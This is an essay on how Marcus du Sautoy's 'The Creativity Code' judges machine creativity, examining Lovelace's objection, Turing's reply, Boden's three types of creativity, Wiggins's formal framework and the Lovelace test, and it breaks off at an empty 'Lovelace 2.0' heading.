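# Marcus du Sautoy's criteria for machine creativity: Boden's categories and the Lovelace test

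## The question the book asks and its three basic criteria

*The Creativity Code* (2019) is a popular book by the British mathematician Marcus du Sautoy about whether machines can be creative and how we could tell. Du Sautoy is a professor of mathematics at Oxford, where he holds the Simonyi chair for the Public Understanding of Science. The book's sixteen chapters cover programs that play Go, paint, compose music, write stories and prove theorems. He admits at the start that nearly all the art he knows is Western, though he suspects art is about as difficult for a machine everywhere.

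As a mathematician, du Sautoy has a personal stake in the question. In the opening chapter he wonders whether humans will still work as mathematicians in a few decades, since computers are good at numbers and logic, and mathematics seems to consist of both. He answers that mathematics also takes intuition and a sense of beauty. In a later essay for the Swedish organisation Media Evolution, he calls creativity his "protective shield" against AI, arguing that a computer can churn out long and complex proofs, but mathematicians choose which theorems are worth having. He told an interviewer for the Goethe-Institut's *The Machine that Unleashes Our Creativity* that the chess computer Deep Blue had already frightened mathematicians by beating Garry Kasparov. They consoled themselves that Go, which relies on intuition and pattern, was closer to what they did, until the program AlphaGo mastered it.

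Michael Harris, a number theorist who reviewed the book in his newsletter Silicon Reckoner, thinks the anxiety is genuine and shares it, but he objects to the word "job". He thinks du Sautoy conflates losing a livelihood with losing an activity that gives life meaning. Both losses have come much closer since 2019. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* dates the realisation that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics to about the middle of May 2026. Yates (2026) wrote in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that people would remember that November's AI-assisted proof as the moment they saw AI overtake humans in arguably the most difficult mental endeavour. The definition of creativity therefore matters if creativity is what protects mathematicians.

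### Lovelace's objection

The best-known argument that a machine cannot create anything comes from Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she published an English translation of an article by the Italian military engineer L. F. Menabrea on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She included her own long *Notes by the Translator*. In Note G she writes that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She adds that it can follow an analysis but cannot anticipate any analytical truth.

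The example that ends the note shows what Lovelace means by ordering. It is a computation of the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions important in analysis. She derives a formula that yields each number from the ones before it, breaks the formula into elementary operations of arithmetic, and assigns the operations to punched cards. Operations 13 to 23 repeat for each further number. She does not need to know the answers beforehand, because the engine carries out the procedure she gives it. She remarks of an earlier problem that knowing the series of operations is enough, even if nobody has ever worked the formula out.

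So her objection leaves room for results that nobody foresaw. Just before Note G she observes that one could invent arbitrary laws for series, set the engine to work, and get numbers nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she considers this little more than a philosophical amusement. In Note A she goes further, suggesting that if someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in a form suited to the machine, it "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music of any degree of complexity". Somebody would first have to reduce harmony to operations. Du Sautoy infers that for Lovelace any creativity in the music would belong to the coder, which seems a fair reading, although she does not say so herself.

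In the British edition, du Sautoy misquotes Lovelace's crucial sentence as "It can do whatever we order it to perform", leaving out "know how to". (Harris, whose extracts have American spelling, quotes the missing words, so the slip may occur only in the British text.) Read literally, the shortened sentence means that the engine can obey any order, even one to write a great symphony, which Lovelace surely didn't believe. It also turns her objection into a point about obedience, which doesn't rule out originality, since a composer who writes a mass to commission does what the patron ordered and may still originate the music. In Lovelace's own wording, the limit is our knowledge of a method. The missing words would have helped du Sautoy's case, because they make the objection better and because this is the version that machine learning challenges, now that engineers order results they don't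 know how to produce step by step.

Other writers add the word "only" to Lovelace's sentence. The Marginalian's *Decoding the Mystery of Intuition* (2026) prints it in square brackets, so that the engine can do *only* what we know how to order. The computing pioneer Alan Turing (1950) had already pointed out, in a footnote to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, that Lovelace did not use the word. Strictly, her sentence describes what the engine can do and sets no upper limit. The limit comes from the sentences on either side, about originating and anticipating, so "only" is a reasonable interpretation of the passage even if it misreports the sentence.

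### Turing's reply

Turing grants that Lovelace had no evidence for crediting the engine with more. But he notes that it was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could mimic any other digital machine. If some digital machine can think for itself, then in a sense the engine could too. He then considers a variant of the objection, that a machine can never do anything really new, and asks who can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching.

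Turing prefers another variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise, because he can answer it from his own experience: "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He admits that this happens largely because he calculates in a hurry. A critic will reply that the surprise comes from a creative act in Turing's mind and is no credit to the machine. Turing answers that finding something surprising takes a creative act whether it comes from a machine, a book or another person. He suspects the critic of assuming that anyone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once, a fallacy to which mathematicians and philosophers are prone.

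The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix, in *What got lost in translation*, objects that Turing changed the subject from originating to surprising. Any event we fail to predict surprises us in a trivial sense. A rainbow can cause even the deeper kind of surprise, which she likens to wonder and which makes us question how we understand the world. Her logic is right, because surprise depends on what an observer expected and is therefore poor evidence of where a work originated. Du Sautoy separates the two by making surprise one of his three basic criteria and then requiring, in what he calls the Lovelace test, that the work be more than an expression of the coder's creativity.

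Turing's discussion of learning machines bears more directly on "know how". He proposes to program something like a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educate it, partly through rewards and punishments. In ordinary computing, we aim for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. But the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so Turing finds it strange to insist that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do.

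### Why bottom-up code reopens the question

Du Sautoy's case depends on the same contrast. In top-down code the programmer writes the rules by hand. Harris gives the example of a program with a separate instruction for each picture, telling it to answer "cat" or "not cat", which copes badly with anything the programmer didn't anticipate. Bottom-up code is du Sautoy's name for machine learning, in which the programmer sets up a system that adjusts its own behaviour in response to data. The programmer doesn't need to understand how humans recognise a cat, and may not understand how the trained program does it. According to du Sautoy, today's coders hope to prove Lovelace wrong with this approach by getting more out of a machine than they put in.

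In the second chapter of the American edition, *Three Types of Creativity*, du Sautoy writes that top-down coders "were never very surprised by what their algorithms produced". This is too strong, since Turing was often surprised, in 1950, by machines that nobody had trained. He had also written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to work out from its replies what it would do next. Training changes how well programmers can explain the output. With patience, Turing could have traced his own program's reply line by line, but the builder of a trained system can run the same trace and still be unable to give the reason for the output. Du Sautoy acknowledged to New Humanist (2019) that the idea of code that learns is old, and that the new developments are processing power and enough data to learn from.

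A defender of Lovelace could reply that the engineers did know how to order the *learning*, and that everything the system does follows from the learning procedure and the data. Turing saw a similar puzzle in how a learning machine's rules could change, since the rules that govern it must describe its behaviour whatever its history, and so never change. He replied that the rules that do change are more modest ones, which hold only temporarily. The defender can keep Lovelace's sentence true this way, but must accept that people can order a machine to acquire an ability they cannot spell out themselves. Lovelace, by contrast, spelled out how the machine should compute the Bernoulli numbers.

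### Novelty, surprise and value

Whether such a machine creates anything depends on the standard used. Du Sautoy defines creativity as a drive to produce something new, surprising and valuable. He goes on to explain the three adjectives, which describe the product, but not "drive", which describes the creator.

Du Sautoy considers novelty easy to produce. His own computer can propose endless new symmetrical objects, but hardly any of them would interest anyone. Whether a chord or a brushstroke counts as new also depends on what the culture of that time and place has already heard or seen.

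Du Sautoy uses "surprise" to mean a break in a pattern of thought, as when we think we can see how a story will develop and it goes somewhere else. He requires more than unexpectedness. When an interviewer for the Goethe-Institut suggested that the first person to kill a mammoth with a stick or stone was creative, because the method was new, useful and surprising, du Sautoy disagreed. He thought the invention lacked surprise and engaged the emotions less. This verdict looks doubtful if surprise means a broken expectation, because the other hunters presumably expected to keep fighting mammoths with their bare hands. It makes sense only if a surprise must also move people and change how they look at things, in which case the second criterion already contains part of the third.

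Value is the hardest of the three to define. Du Sautoy asks whether it is a matter of price or of recognition by others, and notes that he might value a poem of his own that nobody else would. A novel full of twists can surprise its readers and still have little value. Du Sautoy's working answer is that people will generally recognise value in a new approach when others begin to adopt it and it changes how they see or experience things. He connects this with Kant's phrase "exemplary originality", which he takes to mean an original act that inspires others. Adoption can be observed, but it takes time, so someone judging a work on the day it appears can only guess at its value. Good work may also go unadopted because nobody came across it.

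### The symmetrical object

Du Sautoy's main illustration is a discovery of his own. After years of work and what he describes as a flash of inspiration, he wrote down the blueprint for a symmetrical object that nobody had known was possible. Its connection with number theory surprised him and other mathematicians. The discovery was valuable because it suggested a new way to approach an area full of unsolved problems.

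He does not name the object in that chapter, but the description fits a group that du Sautoy (2001), in *A nilpotent group and its elliptic curve*, had published. A group is, roughly, a collection of symmetries together with the rule for performing one after another, and "nilpotent" means that its members come close, in a precise sense, to giving the same result in either order. One way to study an infinite group *G* is to count the smaller groups inside it. Write *a*(*n*) for the number of subgroups of index *n*, where the index measures how many copies of the subgroup it takes to fill *G*. For each prime *p* the counts at powers of *p* go into a single function, the local zeta function:

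ζ(*s*) = 1 + *a*(*p*)*p*^(−*s*) + *a*(*p*²)*p*^(−2*s*) + …

Fritz Grunewald, Dan Segal and Geoff Smith had asked whether these functions vary uniformly with *p*, roughly according to a finite list of fixed formulas. Du Sautoy's group is a counterexample. Its counts depend on the number of solutions to *y*² = *x*³ − *x* modulo *p*, that is, keeping only remainders after division by *p*. The equation describes an elliptic curve, a central object of number theory, and the number of solutions varies irregularly, with 7 modulo 5, 7 again modulo 13, and 15 modulo 17. No finite list of polynomials in *p* gives these numbers for every prime.

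The example suits the criteria rather well. A computer could have listed new nilpotent groups indefinitely, so novelty alone would have meant little. The surprise can be judged against a definite question, because other mathematicians had already raised the issue of uniformity in print. There are also signs of adoption. Griffin (2002), in *Associating curves of low genus to infinite nilpotent groups*, generalised the construction to a whole class of groups. Ten years later du Sautoy and Vaughan-Lee (2012) used the original group to obtain a result bearing on Higman's PORC conjecture, which concerns how the number of groups of order *p*ⁿ varies with the prime *p*. Griffin's paper is the better evidence, since du Sautoy co-wrote the other. One might still object that du Sautoy discovered the group rather than created it. He told the Goethe-Institut that he constantly wrestles with that distinction,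 and that to discover something one must first imagine that it is there to find.

### Who judges surprise and value

In the first chapter, du Sautoy does not credit the three criteria to anyone, writing only that people who try to define creativity "usually circle around three ideas". But when speaking to New Humanist and the Goethe-Institut, and on James Taylor's podcast *The Creativity Code*, he attributes the definition to Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist and philosopher who also divided creativity into three types. He had come across her theories while serving on a Royal Society committee on the effects of machine learning. On the podcast he calls the definition a starting point. He also tells New Humanist that a machine will not be creative until it has intentions and an inner world that it feels a need to share, a condition that the three criteria do not include.

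Attributing the criteria to Boden does not settle who should apply them, and du Sautoy's examples involve different judges. The symmetrical object surprised its maker and his fellow specialists, but would have meant nothing to most people. In the Media Evolution essay, he says that bottom-up code can be creative because it may surprise the humans who set it going. Those humans are the programmers, and a programmer's astonishment at a tune is weak evidence that a musician would find it fresh.

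In the same essay, he says we can judge novelty objectively, but surprise and value are "much more subjective". He argues that both are still within a machine's reach because people have embedded them in art over the centuries, and code can learn from that art what might surprise and reward an audience now. He compares this to his training as a mathematician, when he absorbed earlier generations' sense of what was worth proving by reading the theorems they had valued.

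Du Sautoy's argument is stronger for value than for surprise. Tastes have some continuity, so a program that has learned what people valued in the past has a fair basis for guessing what they will value next, as a doctoral student does. But works become less surprising as people get to know them. A key change that startled Schubert's first listeners is now familiar to anyone who knows his music, and a program that reproduced it would meet expectations that Schubert helped to form. To surprise people today, the program would have to learn how surprising works related to the expectations of their time, then apply that relation to current expectations. Du Sautoy's argument does not rule this out, but the program would need evidence of what audiences expected before they heard the works, in addition to the works themselves.

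## Which kind of creativity: Boden's three types

How much a work surprises people depends on what they expected, including whether they thought it unlikely or impossible. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the introduction to the 2004 edition of her book *The Creative Mind*, Boden uses this difference to separate three types of creativity, each with its own kind of surprise.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in a new way. A physicist who compares the atom to the solar system does this, as did the cartoonists who drew Ken Livingstone, London's first elected mayor, with a newt's crest and tail. The combination is surprising because it is improbable, like a 100-to-1 outsider winning the Derby. Boden adds that the ideas need some intelligible link. The cartoons worked because readers knew that Livingstone was fond of newts.

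Exploratory and transformational creativity both depend on what Boden calls a conceptual space, a structured style of thinking whose rules determine which ideas are possible. People usually absorb these styles, such as the sonnet or tonal harmony, from their culture. Some spaces are so small that people have exhausted them, as players have with the moves in noughts and crosses, but nobody will ever write every possible sonnet. Even experts may be unable to state a space's rules. An architectural historian called the unity of Frank Lloyd Wright's Prairie houses "occult", but Boden's *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998) describes a formal grammar that generates all of them, along with others Wright never designed.

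Exploratory creativity finds new things within the existing rules of a conceptual space. Boden compares it to turning off the motorway onto a road that was on the map but that you had never noticed. You are surprised that the style had room for the idea. Transformational creativity changes the rules so that previously impossible ideas become possible, and people are astonished that anyone could have had such an idea. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, gives the example of the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé. Under the rule that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, benzene could not be a ring. Kekulé changed the rule by closing the string, which gave chemists the field of aromatic chemistry to explore.

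### New to whom

Boden also distinguishes psychological creativity, which produces an idea that is new to the person who has it, from historical creativity, which produces an idea that, as far as we know, no one has had before. She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* comparing the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's remark is no less imaginative because Shakespeare made the comparison first. Boden would hesitate to say this only if an adult had steered the conversation and supplied some of the key ideas.

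Her hesitation matters for trained machines, because their training data usually includes *Macbeth*. To credit a machine with psychological creativity, a judge has to know what was in that data. Historical creativity is often easier to check, since a theorem that appears nowhere in the literature was presumably not in the data either. But the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, points out that even historical creativity is relative, since an idea can be old in one society and new in another.

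Du Sautoy uses the distinction to explain how he trains doctoral students. They practise on problems whose answers other people already know, in the hope that repeated acts of personal creativity will eventually lead to something new to everyone.

### Du Sautoy's examples

Du Sautoy adopts Boden's types with some changes of emphasis. He describes exploration as work at the "outer edges" of what the rules allow, and cites Bach's preludes and fugues as an example. For Boden, the portrait artists of Leicester Square are also exploring when they produce another likeness, though perhaps not adventurously.

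Du Sautoy's mathematical example of exploration is the classification of the finite simple groups. These are the finite groups that don't break down into smaller ones, much as prime numbers don't factor into smaller numbers. Four axioms define a group, and mathematicians spent 150 years finding every finite simple group that satisfies them. One is the Monster, which has more symmetries than the Earth has atoms and fits no pattern among the other groups. The example suits Boden's definition well because the axioms never changed and the Monster always satisfied them.

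Du Sautoy's example of combination is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is, roughly, that a finite three-dimensional space without an edge must be a stretched or bent sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Du Sautoy says Perelman realised that the way a liquid flows over a surface can be used to classify the possible surfaces. This is misleading in two ways. First, the mathematicians let the geometry of the space itself change over time, rather than studying a liquid on a fixed surface. The change follows an equation resembling the one for heat, so uneven curvature tends to smooth out. Second, Richard Hamilton introduced this "Ricci flow" in 1982 and later planned an attack on the conjecture with it. Perelman's great achievement, two decades after Hamilton introduced the flow, was to control the places where it breaks down. Hamilton was therefore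 largely responsible for combining the two fields, and much of Perelman's work looks more like exploration of Hamilton's approach.

Du Sautoy's example of transformation is the square root of minus one. Mathematicians had assumed that no number has a negative square, until some of them began calculating with such numbers in the mid-sixteenth century. Descartes later called them imaginary, to indicate that they did not exist. Du Sautoy compares transformations to water suddenly freezing, and he said on James Taylor's podcast that something seems to appear out of nothing. Boden would agree that it seems to, but in *A Polymath at Play*, a 2014 interview with the *American Journal of Play*, she says that a transformed idea is always related to what went before, even if people take years to see the relation.

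### The 97 per cent

Du Sautoy writes that Boden "believes that exploration accounts for 97 percent of human creativity", but gives no source for the number. In *A Polymath at Play*, Boden makes a narrower claim, estimating that 97 per cent, "maybe more", of the creative output of professional artists and scientists is exploratory. She offers no count to support the estimate. In her own articles she makes the same point without a number, and in 2009 she wrote only of the "vast majority" of such people's historically creative work.

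Extending the figure to all human creativity doesn't fit Boden's theory. She counts witty remarks and the enjoyment of political cartoons as creative, and many of these are combinational. She also thinks combination comes most easily to people. The difference affects du Sautoy's argument because he goes on to say that computers excel at exploration. A reader could easily conclude that machines are already suited to nearly everything we call creative, which Boden's estimate does not support.

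### What machines should find easy

Du Sautoy expects machines to do best at exploration, because they can calculate far faster than a brain and so are suited to pushing rules to extremes. He sees "interesting hints" of promise in combination. He imagines crossing an algorithm that plays the blues with the music of Pierre Boulez, which might create a new sound world or a "dismal cacophony". He thinks transformation is the real challenge.

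In 1998 Boden also judged exploration the most successful type of creativity in computing, but she stressed how much human work it took. Somebody first had to understand the style well enough to write down its rules. For example, an accomplished jazz saxophonist wrote a program that improvised like Charlie Parker. Bottom-up code has removed much of this work because it can learn a style from examples.

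Boden and du Sautoy disagree about how hard combinational creativity is for AI. In 2009 Boden called it the *hardest* type. A computer can pair ideas "until kingdom come", but to find the interesting pairs it needs something like a person's store of knowledge. Seeing why sleep resembles knitting, for example, requires knowing that worry keeps people awake and that knitting can mend a torn sleeve. No system had such a store when she wrote. Large language models have since acquired much of it from vast amounts of text, so du Sautoy's more hopeful forecast has held up better. In his example, though, the coder has to choose two genres that will fuse well, and that choice may be the most creative part.

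### The meta rule

Du Sautoy thinks there is a "meta rule" for transformational creativity, though it looks difficult to program: "start by dropping constraints and see what emerges". The creative part is choosing which constraint to drop, or which to add, so that the result has value. He also worries that algorithms may be condemned to produce more of the same because they learn from the data we give them. He asks, but leaves open, whether a computer would ever think of the square root of minus one if all its data indicated that no number has a negative square. He answers the general worry by saying that a programmer can tell a system to change course, or even to behave irrationally, and he considers machine learning quite good at this.

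Wiggins gives us a way to test this argument. He starts with a universe *U* of all possible ideas and describes a creator by three sets of rules. The set *R* says what is allowed, and so picks out the conceptual space *C*:

*C* = {*c* in *U* : *R* allows *c*}

The set *T* contains the rules for searching, or getting from existing ideas to new ones. The set *E* contains the rules for valuing what the search finds. An exploratory creator starts from a blank idea, applies *T* repeatedly, and keeps the results that are valuable according to *E*. An expert organist and a struggling student who harmonise a tune in the style of Bach use the same *R* but different *T*.

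Wiggins then points out that rules are written in some language, so a creator can search through possible rule sets just as it searched through ideas. This search needs its own rules for which rule sets are allowed, how to get from one to another, and which are worth having. At a minimum, a new rule set is worth having if it lets the creator reach a new idea that is valuable under the original *E*. Transformation is therefore exploration of a space of rule sets. Du Sautoy's meta rule is a method for searching that space, and a programmer can write one.

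### Applying it to the square root of minus one

For a mathematician of 1540, *R* can contain the laws of arithmetic, the ordering of numbers by size, and the rule that no square is negative. *T* contains methods for solving equations, and *E* gives a high value to numbers that solve them. A program could try every way of dropping rules from *R*. With *n* rules, there are 2ⁿ − 1 ways to drop one or more, which is only 1,023 for ten rules.

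But deleting the ban alone does not help the program, because the ban follows from the other rules. Every number except zero is positive or negative, and two numbers of the same sign have a positive product, so no square can be negative. The program must also give up the ordering, at least in any form that respects multiplication. It can then keep the ordinary laws of arithmetic and obtain the complex numbers *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1. Du Sautoy says that the new number did not contradict previous mathematics, which is true of arithmetic, but mathematicians had to give up the ordering.

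Changing other rules has different results. Boden's mathematical example in *A Polymath at Play* is Euclid's last axiom, about parallel lines. It doesn't follow from the rest, so geometers could replace it and keep the others. The rule against dividing by zero can't be dropped so easily. If some number *x* satisfied 0 × *x* = 1, while anything times zero was still 0, then 1 would equal 0 and all numbers would be the same. The meta rule applies equally to all these rules, and provides no way to distinguish a change that produces a new geometry from one that makes all numbers equal.

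Du Sautoy's doubt about data is a separate matter, and here the history helps. Wiggins notes that a creator's search method may lead outside the space its rules allow. He calls this aberration, and calls it productive when some of the forbidden results, but not all, turn out to be valuable. Something like it happened with cubic equations. Gerolamo Cardano published a formula for them in 1545. Applied to *x*³ = 15*x* + 4, it gives

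*x* = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121)

The square roots are forbidden, yet *x* = 4 solves the equation. In 1572 Rafael Bombelli treated √−1 as if it obeyed the usual laws, found that the two cube roots were 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1, and added them to get 4. He had followed an accepted method outside the accepted space and reached an answer that was correct by existing standards.

A computer that had learned the cubic formula would therefore have had a reason to consider imaginary numbers, even if every book in its data denied that they existed. Du Sautoy's computer is given the denial without the formula that Bombelli had. His worry is sound for a system whose data contain only examples that obey the rules, but mathematical data also contain methods, such as the cubic formula.

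Wiggins adds that a creator must be "in some sense aware" of its rules to search for better ones, a condition that bottom-up code might still fail to meet. Without that awareness, finding better rules by luck is mere serendipity. A program trained only to imitate chorales has no list of rules to drop one from, but a language model trained on textbooks can write out the axioms of arithmetic and propose a change. That seems enough for Wiggins's search, whether or not the model is aware in any richer sense.

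### Judging the results

Programs could alter their own rules decades before du Sautoy's book, but knowing which changes to keep is harder. Boden describes a 1991 program by Karl Sims that displayed twelve images at a time and let a person pick one or two to breed the next generation. It could nest one image-making program inside another, and its images sometimes looked nothing like their parents. Sims left the choosing to people because he didn't know which visual qualities to tell the program to favour. Boden calls the system "almost too transformational" because it could not keep to any style long enough to explore it.

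In 1998 Boden predicted that AI would find it easier to generate new ideas than to evaluate them. The mathematical program AM had built-in tests of interestingness but still produced far more useless ideas than powerful ones. Transformational creativity makes evaluation harder, because ideas in a new conceptual space may need at least partly new standards.

A machine's prospects when it follows the meta rule depend on whether the old standards survive the change. As Wiggins observes, chemists could judge Kekulé's ring as they would have judged a string, by asking whether it explained the data. Bombelli could check his answer by substituting 4 into the equation. Picasso had no such check. According to Boden in *A Polymath at Play*, even his close artist friends thought *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* was rubbish, and he kept it rolled up for a couple of years. The machine therefore has better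 prospects in mathematics than in painting, although a correct answer is only part of what makes mathematics valuable.

### When judges draw the rules differently

A judge who wants to call an idea transformational must say which rules it broke. The web page *The paradox resolved?* quotes the first edition of *The Creative Mind*, where Boden writes that one must "identify the generative principles with respect to which it is impossible". People can reasonably identify different principles for the same idea.

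Whether the square root of minus one was a transformational or an exploratory creation depends on what counted as a number in 1540. It was transformational if numbers had to have non-negative squares. But if a number was anything that obeyed the laws of arithmetic, and the ban on negative squares was a prejudice, then the complex numbers were in the conceptual space all along and Bombelli explored it. Du Sautoy gives this second view some support when he writes that it had been "a mistake to exclude" the new number.

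Du Sautoy's own symmetrical object is just as hard to place. It satisfies the axioms for a group, which makes it a product of exploration, but he describes his research as applying tools from the study of primes to symmetry, which is combination. Both descriptions are accurate, because the first is about the result and the second is about how he reached it. Wiggins's division between *R* and *T* separates the two. It also allows for a change of method without changing the space, which Boden's three types don't name separately.

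Boden accepts that no sharp line separates exploration from transformation, since even a trivial change of rule allows something that was impossible before. She recommends counting superficial "tweaking" as exploration. But she disputes the idea that Wiggins's account removes the difference, because only exploration leaves all the starting rules intact. Wiggins agrees that the two differ, and says the difference is the level at which the search takes place.

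The Prairie houses suggest that we can tell a tweak from a deeper change by how much depends on the feature being changed. In the grammar that Boden describes, almost nothing else depends on whether a house has an extra balcony, but many later decisions depend on the fireplace. By this measure, giving up the ordering of the numbers was a deep change, because every argument that uses "greater than" depends on that ordering.

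An idea that changes the rules is not necessarily more important than one found within them. Wiggins points out that a new rule might allow only one new idea, and a dull one, while a search within the old rules might find something that everyone else had failed to find. Mathematicians discovered the Monster group without breaking any axiom, and it would be odd to rank it below a trivial new kind of number for that reason.

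## Who originated the work: the Lovelace test

A work can be new, surprising and valuable even if the machine that produced it contributed nothing. In the Mind Matters interview *Thinking Machines?* (2020), the philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord gives the example of a program that prints a sonnet when the conversation calls for one. If the programmer typed in the sonnet beforehand, he or she deserves the credit. A judge therefore needs to know where a work came from as well as how good it is.

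The Lovelace test is meant to settle who originated a work. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed it in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). They wanted a test for minds, and took from Lovelace the idea that we should not credit a computer with a mind until it originates something.

### The three conditions

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2021), in *Creativity and Machine Learning*, give the definition in full. An artificial agent *A*, designed by a human *H*, passes if and only if:

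1. *A* produces an output *o*.
2. *A* does so through processes it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error.
3. *H*, or someone with *H*'s knowledge and resources, cannot explain how *A* produced *o* by appeal to *A*'s architecture, knowledge base and core functions.

The second condition requires the process to be repeatable, not the output. A language model that picks its words partly at random may never write the same poem twice, but it can repeat the process that produced the poem.

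Bringsjord and his co-authors illustrate the point about errors with a car factory, in a passage that *The Lovelace Test Responds* (2015) quotes. A robot attaches a spare tyre to a bumper by mistake, and some designers see in the result an idea for a car that is half saloon and half off-roader. Nobody would credit the robot with a new car. If the mistake was a hardware fluke, it fails the second condition. A programmer's bug can satisfy that condition, because it might put the tyre on every bumper, but it fails the third once a programmer finds the faulty line. *The Lovelace Test Responds* asks who originated the car, if not the robot. The best candidates are the designers, who saw a possibility in what others would have treated as a fault.

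Without the third condition's reference to someone with *H*'s knowledge and resources, a machine could pass merely because its designer had forgotten something.

### Why they rejected the Turing test

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and tries to tell which is which. Bringsjord and his co-authors object that this encourages trickery, because programmers only have to fool the judge. The chatbot Eugene Goostman, which some people said had passed in 2014, posed as a Ukrainian teenager so that judges would excuse its poor English and ignorance. In the Lovelace test, the machine has to baffle its own designer, who knows the tricks built into it.

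The three also called Turing's reply to Lovelace "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, because a machine that surprises us through our own carelessness has not originated anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* defends Turing by arguing that people originate something in nearly every conversation, since they produce new sentences that suit the occasion. On this view, the Turing test already tests for origination. That seems a reasonable standard for a test of minds, since ordinary talk is good evidence of a mind, but it is too low for du Sautoy, who is looking for surprise and value.

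Bringsjord did not expect machines to pass. He told Vice in 2014 that if intelligence involves real free will, it is extremely hard to see how machines could manage it. In Mind Matters' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), he said no AI would pass if judges could demand a work as rich as a full-length novel or one at the frontier of mathematics or logic. He also said no machine could turn a single sentence into a coherent 500-word story unless it plagiarised one. Language models now routinely write such stories, and AI has proved theorems at the frontier of mathematics. His forecasts of what machines could produce were wrong, but whether any machine has passed still depends on the third condition.

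### Du Sautoy's version

In the first chapter of *The Creativity Code*, du Sautoy writes that he "would now like to propose a new test: the Lovelace Test". The chapter does not mention the 2001 paper, although his test has the same name and the same three parts, including the requirement that the output not result from a hardware error.

His first condition is stricter than in the 2001 definition, where any output will do. The algorithm must "originate a creative work of art". Read literally, this is circular, since a judge who already knew that the algorithm had originated something creative would not need the test. It makes sense if "originate" just means "produce" and "creative" means new, surprising and valuable, as his next sentence suggests. The judge then applies these three criteria to the work before asking how it came about, which is an improvement on the original. But "work of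 art" seems to exclude theorems, even though du Sautoy argues in the same chapter that mathematics is highly creative.

Du Sautoy's third condition is looser than the original test's because it requires only that "the programmer" be unable to explain the output. It leaves out anyone else with the same knowledge, so a machine could pass because its programmer had forgotten how it works.

Du Sautoy adds "one extra step" before we can call a machine truly creative: its contribution must be more than an expression of the creativity of the coder or of "the person who built the data set". This is a sensible addition for bottom-up code, where the program's behaviour depends on its data. But the person who builds a data set often only collects other people's work. Suppose a program trained on thousands of poems reproduced an obscure one word for word. It would have gone beyond anything the coder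 or the collector had created, but the credit would still belong to the poet. The extra step should therefore cover everyone whose work is in the data. Du Sautoy does not explain how to measure what a machine has added to other people's work.

Speaking to New Humanist, du Sautoy described the test differently, as a way of looking at how code becomes autonomous from its original coder. Being autonomous is different from being inexplicable. A simple noughts and crosses program plays without its programmer's help, but the programmer can explain every move.

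### Opaque is not the same as creative

The main objection to the third condition is that a machine can be inexplicable without being creative. Du Sautoy remarks that programs help decide mortgage applications and that we often don't understand how they reach their decisions. If the designers can't explain a rejection either, these programs pass the 2001 test, because a rejection is an output and they can repeat the process. They fail du Sautoy's version only because a rejection is not a creative work of art, so their opacity counts in their favour there too.

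A pass could also be temporary. Researchers in interpretability, who study what happens inside trained networks, can already tell what some of the neurons in a language model respond to, but they are far from explaining how a model wrote a particular poem. If they ever do explain it, the model will stop passing, although neither the poem nor the way the model wrote it will have changed.

We don't judge people this way. Bringsjord points out that neuroscientists have no idea how John Updike's brain produced a page of his fiction. If they worked it out, nobody would conclude that Updike had not been creative. Boden regards creativity as an aspect of normal intelligence and doesn't think that explaining it makes it less real. She values computer models because they help to explain how human creativity is possible.

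A defender of the test could reply that inexplicability is only meant as evidence. Designers can often explain an output because they put it there, as with the sonnet, so if they can't explain it, that is some reason to look for another source. This is true, but credit depends on what the explanation is. The programmer gets the credit for a poem the programmer wrote, but if the machine found the poem by trying and rejecting thousands of lines, it may have a good claim even though we understand everything it did. Du Sautoy's extra step addresses this directly, and a judge who could apply it would not need the third condition.

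### Bringsjord on learning systems

Bringsjord has given more than one answer to the objection that trained networks already baffle their designers. In the other half of the 2020 Mind Matters interview, he grants that the networks are black boxes and so meet one of his criteria, but replies that their tasks are too simple to count. Engineers know what staying in a lane involves, even though they may not know how a car learned to do it. He dismisses AlphaGo for a similar reason, since a perfect strategy for Go exists in principle.

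This argument is about how difficult the task is. It may show that lane-keeping is not creative, but it doesn't explain any particular thing a network does. We would also need a different argument for a network that wrote fiction like Flannery O'Connor's, because Bringsjord says we have no algorithm for writing such sentences.

In the later Mind Matters interview, from 2022, du Sautoy says that "we know what's inside those systems" because engineers set up the learning process and knew the data, which was "old data". This is harder to accept, because knowing a network's training data does not tell us how it produced a given paragraph, just as knowing a novelist's schooling and reading would not tell us how she wrote a given page. His remark about old data is more useful as a warning that the credit may belong to earlier writers.

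Bringsjord also thinks the test needs updating for machine learning. In 2020 he suggested replacing the actual developers with an "ideal observer" who fully understands everything that went into the system. If even this observer cannot explain the system's output, he says, the result is truly astonishing.

Whether a machine could produce something that such an observer can't explain depends on what counts as an explanation. In his undergraduate thesis, *A Critique of the Interpretations and Prospects of Artificial Intelligence*, Heffner (2022) counts any reduction of the output to the program's operations and data as an explanation, and concludes that no computer can pass. This follows from his definition, since an ideal observer could follow every step of any program. But brilliant and dull programs then fail alike, so the test can't distinguish them. If we instead required an explanation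 that a human being can understand, many trained networks might pass, but only until our understanding improved, and the opacity objection would apply again.

### Lovelace 2.0

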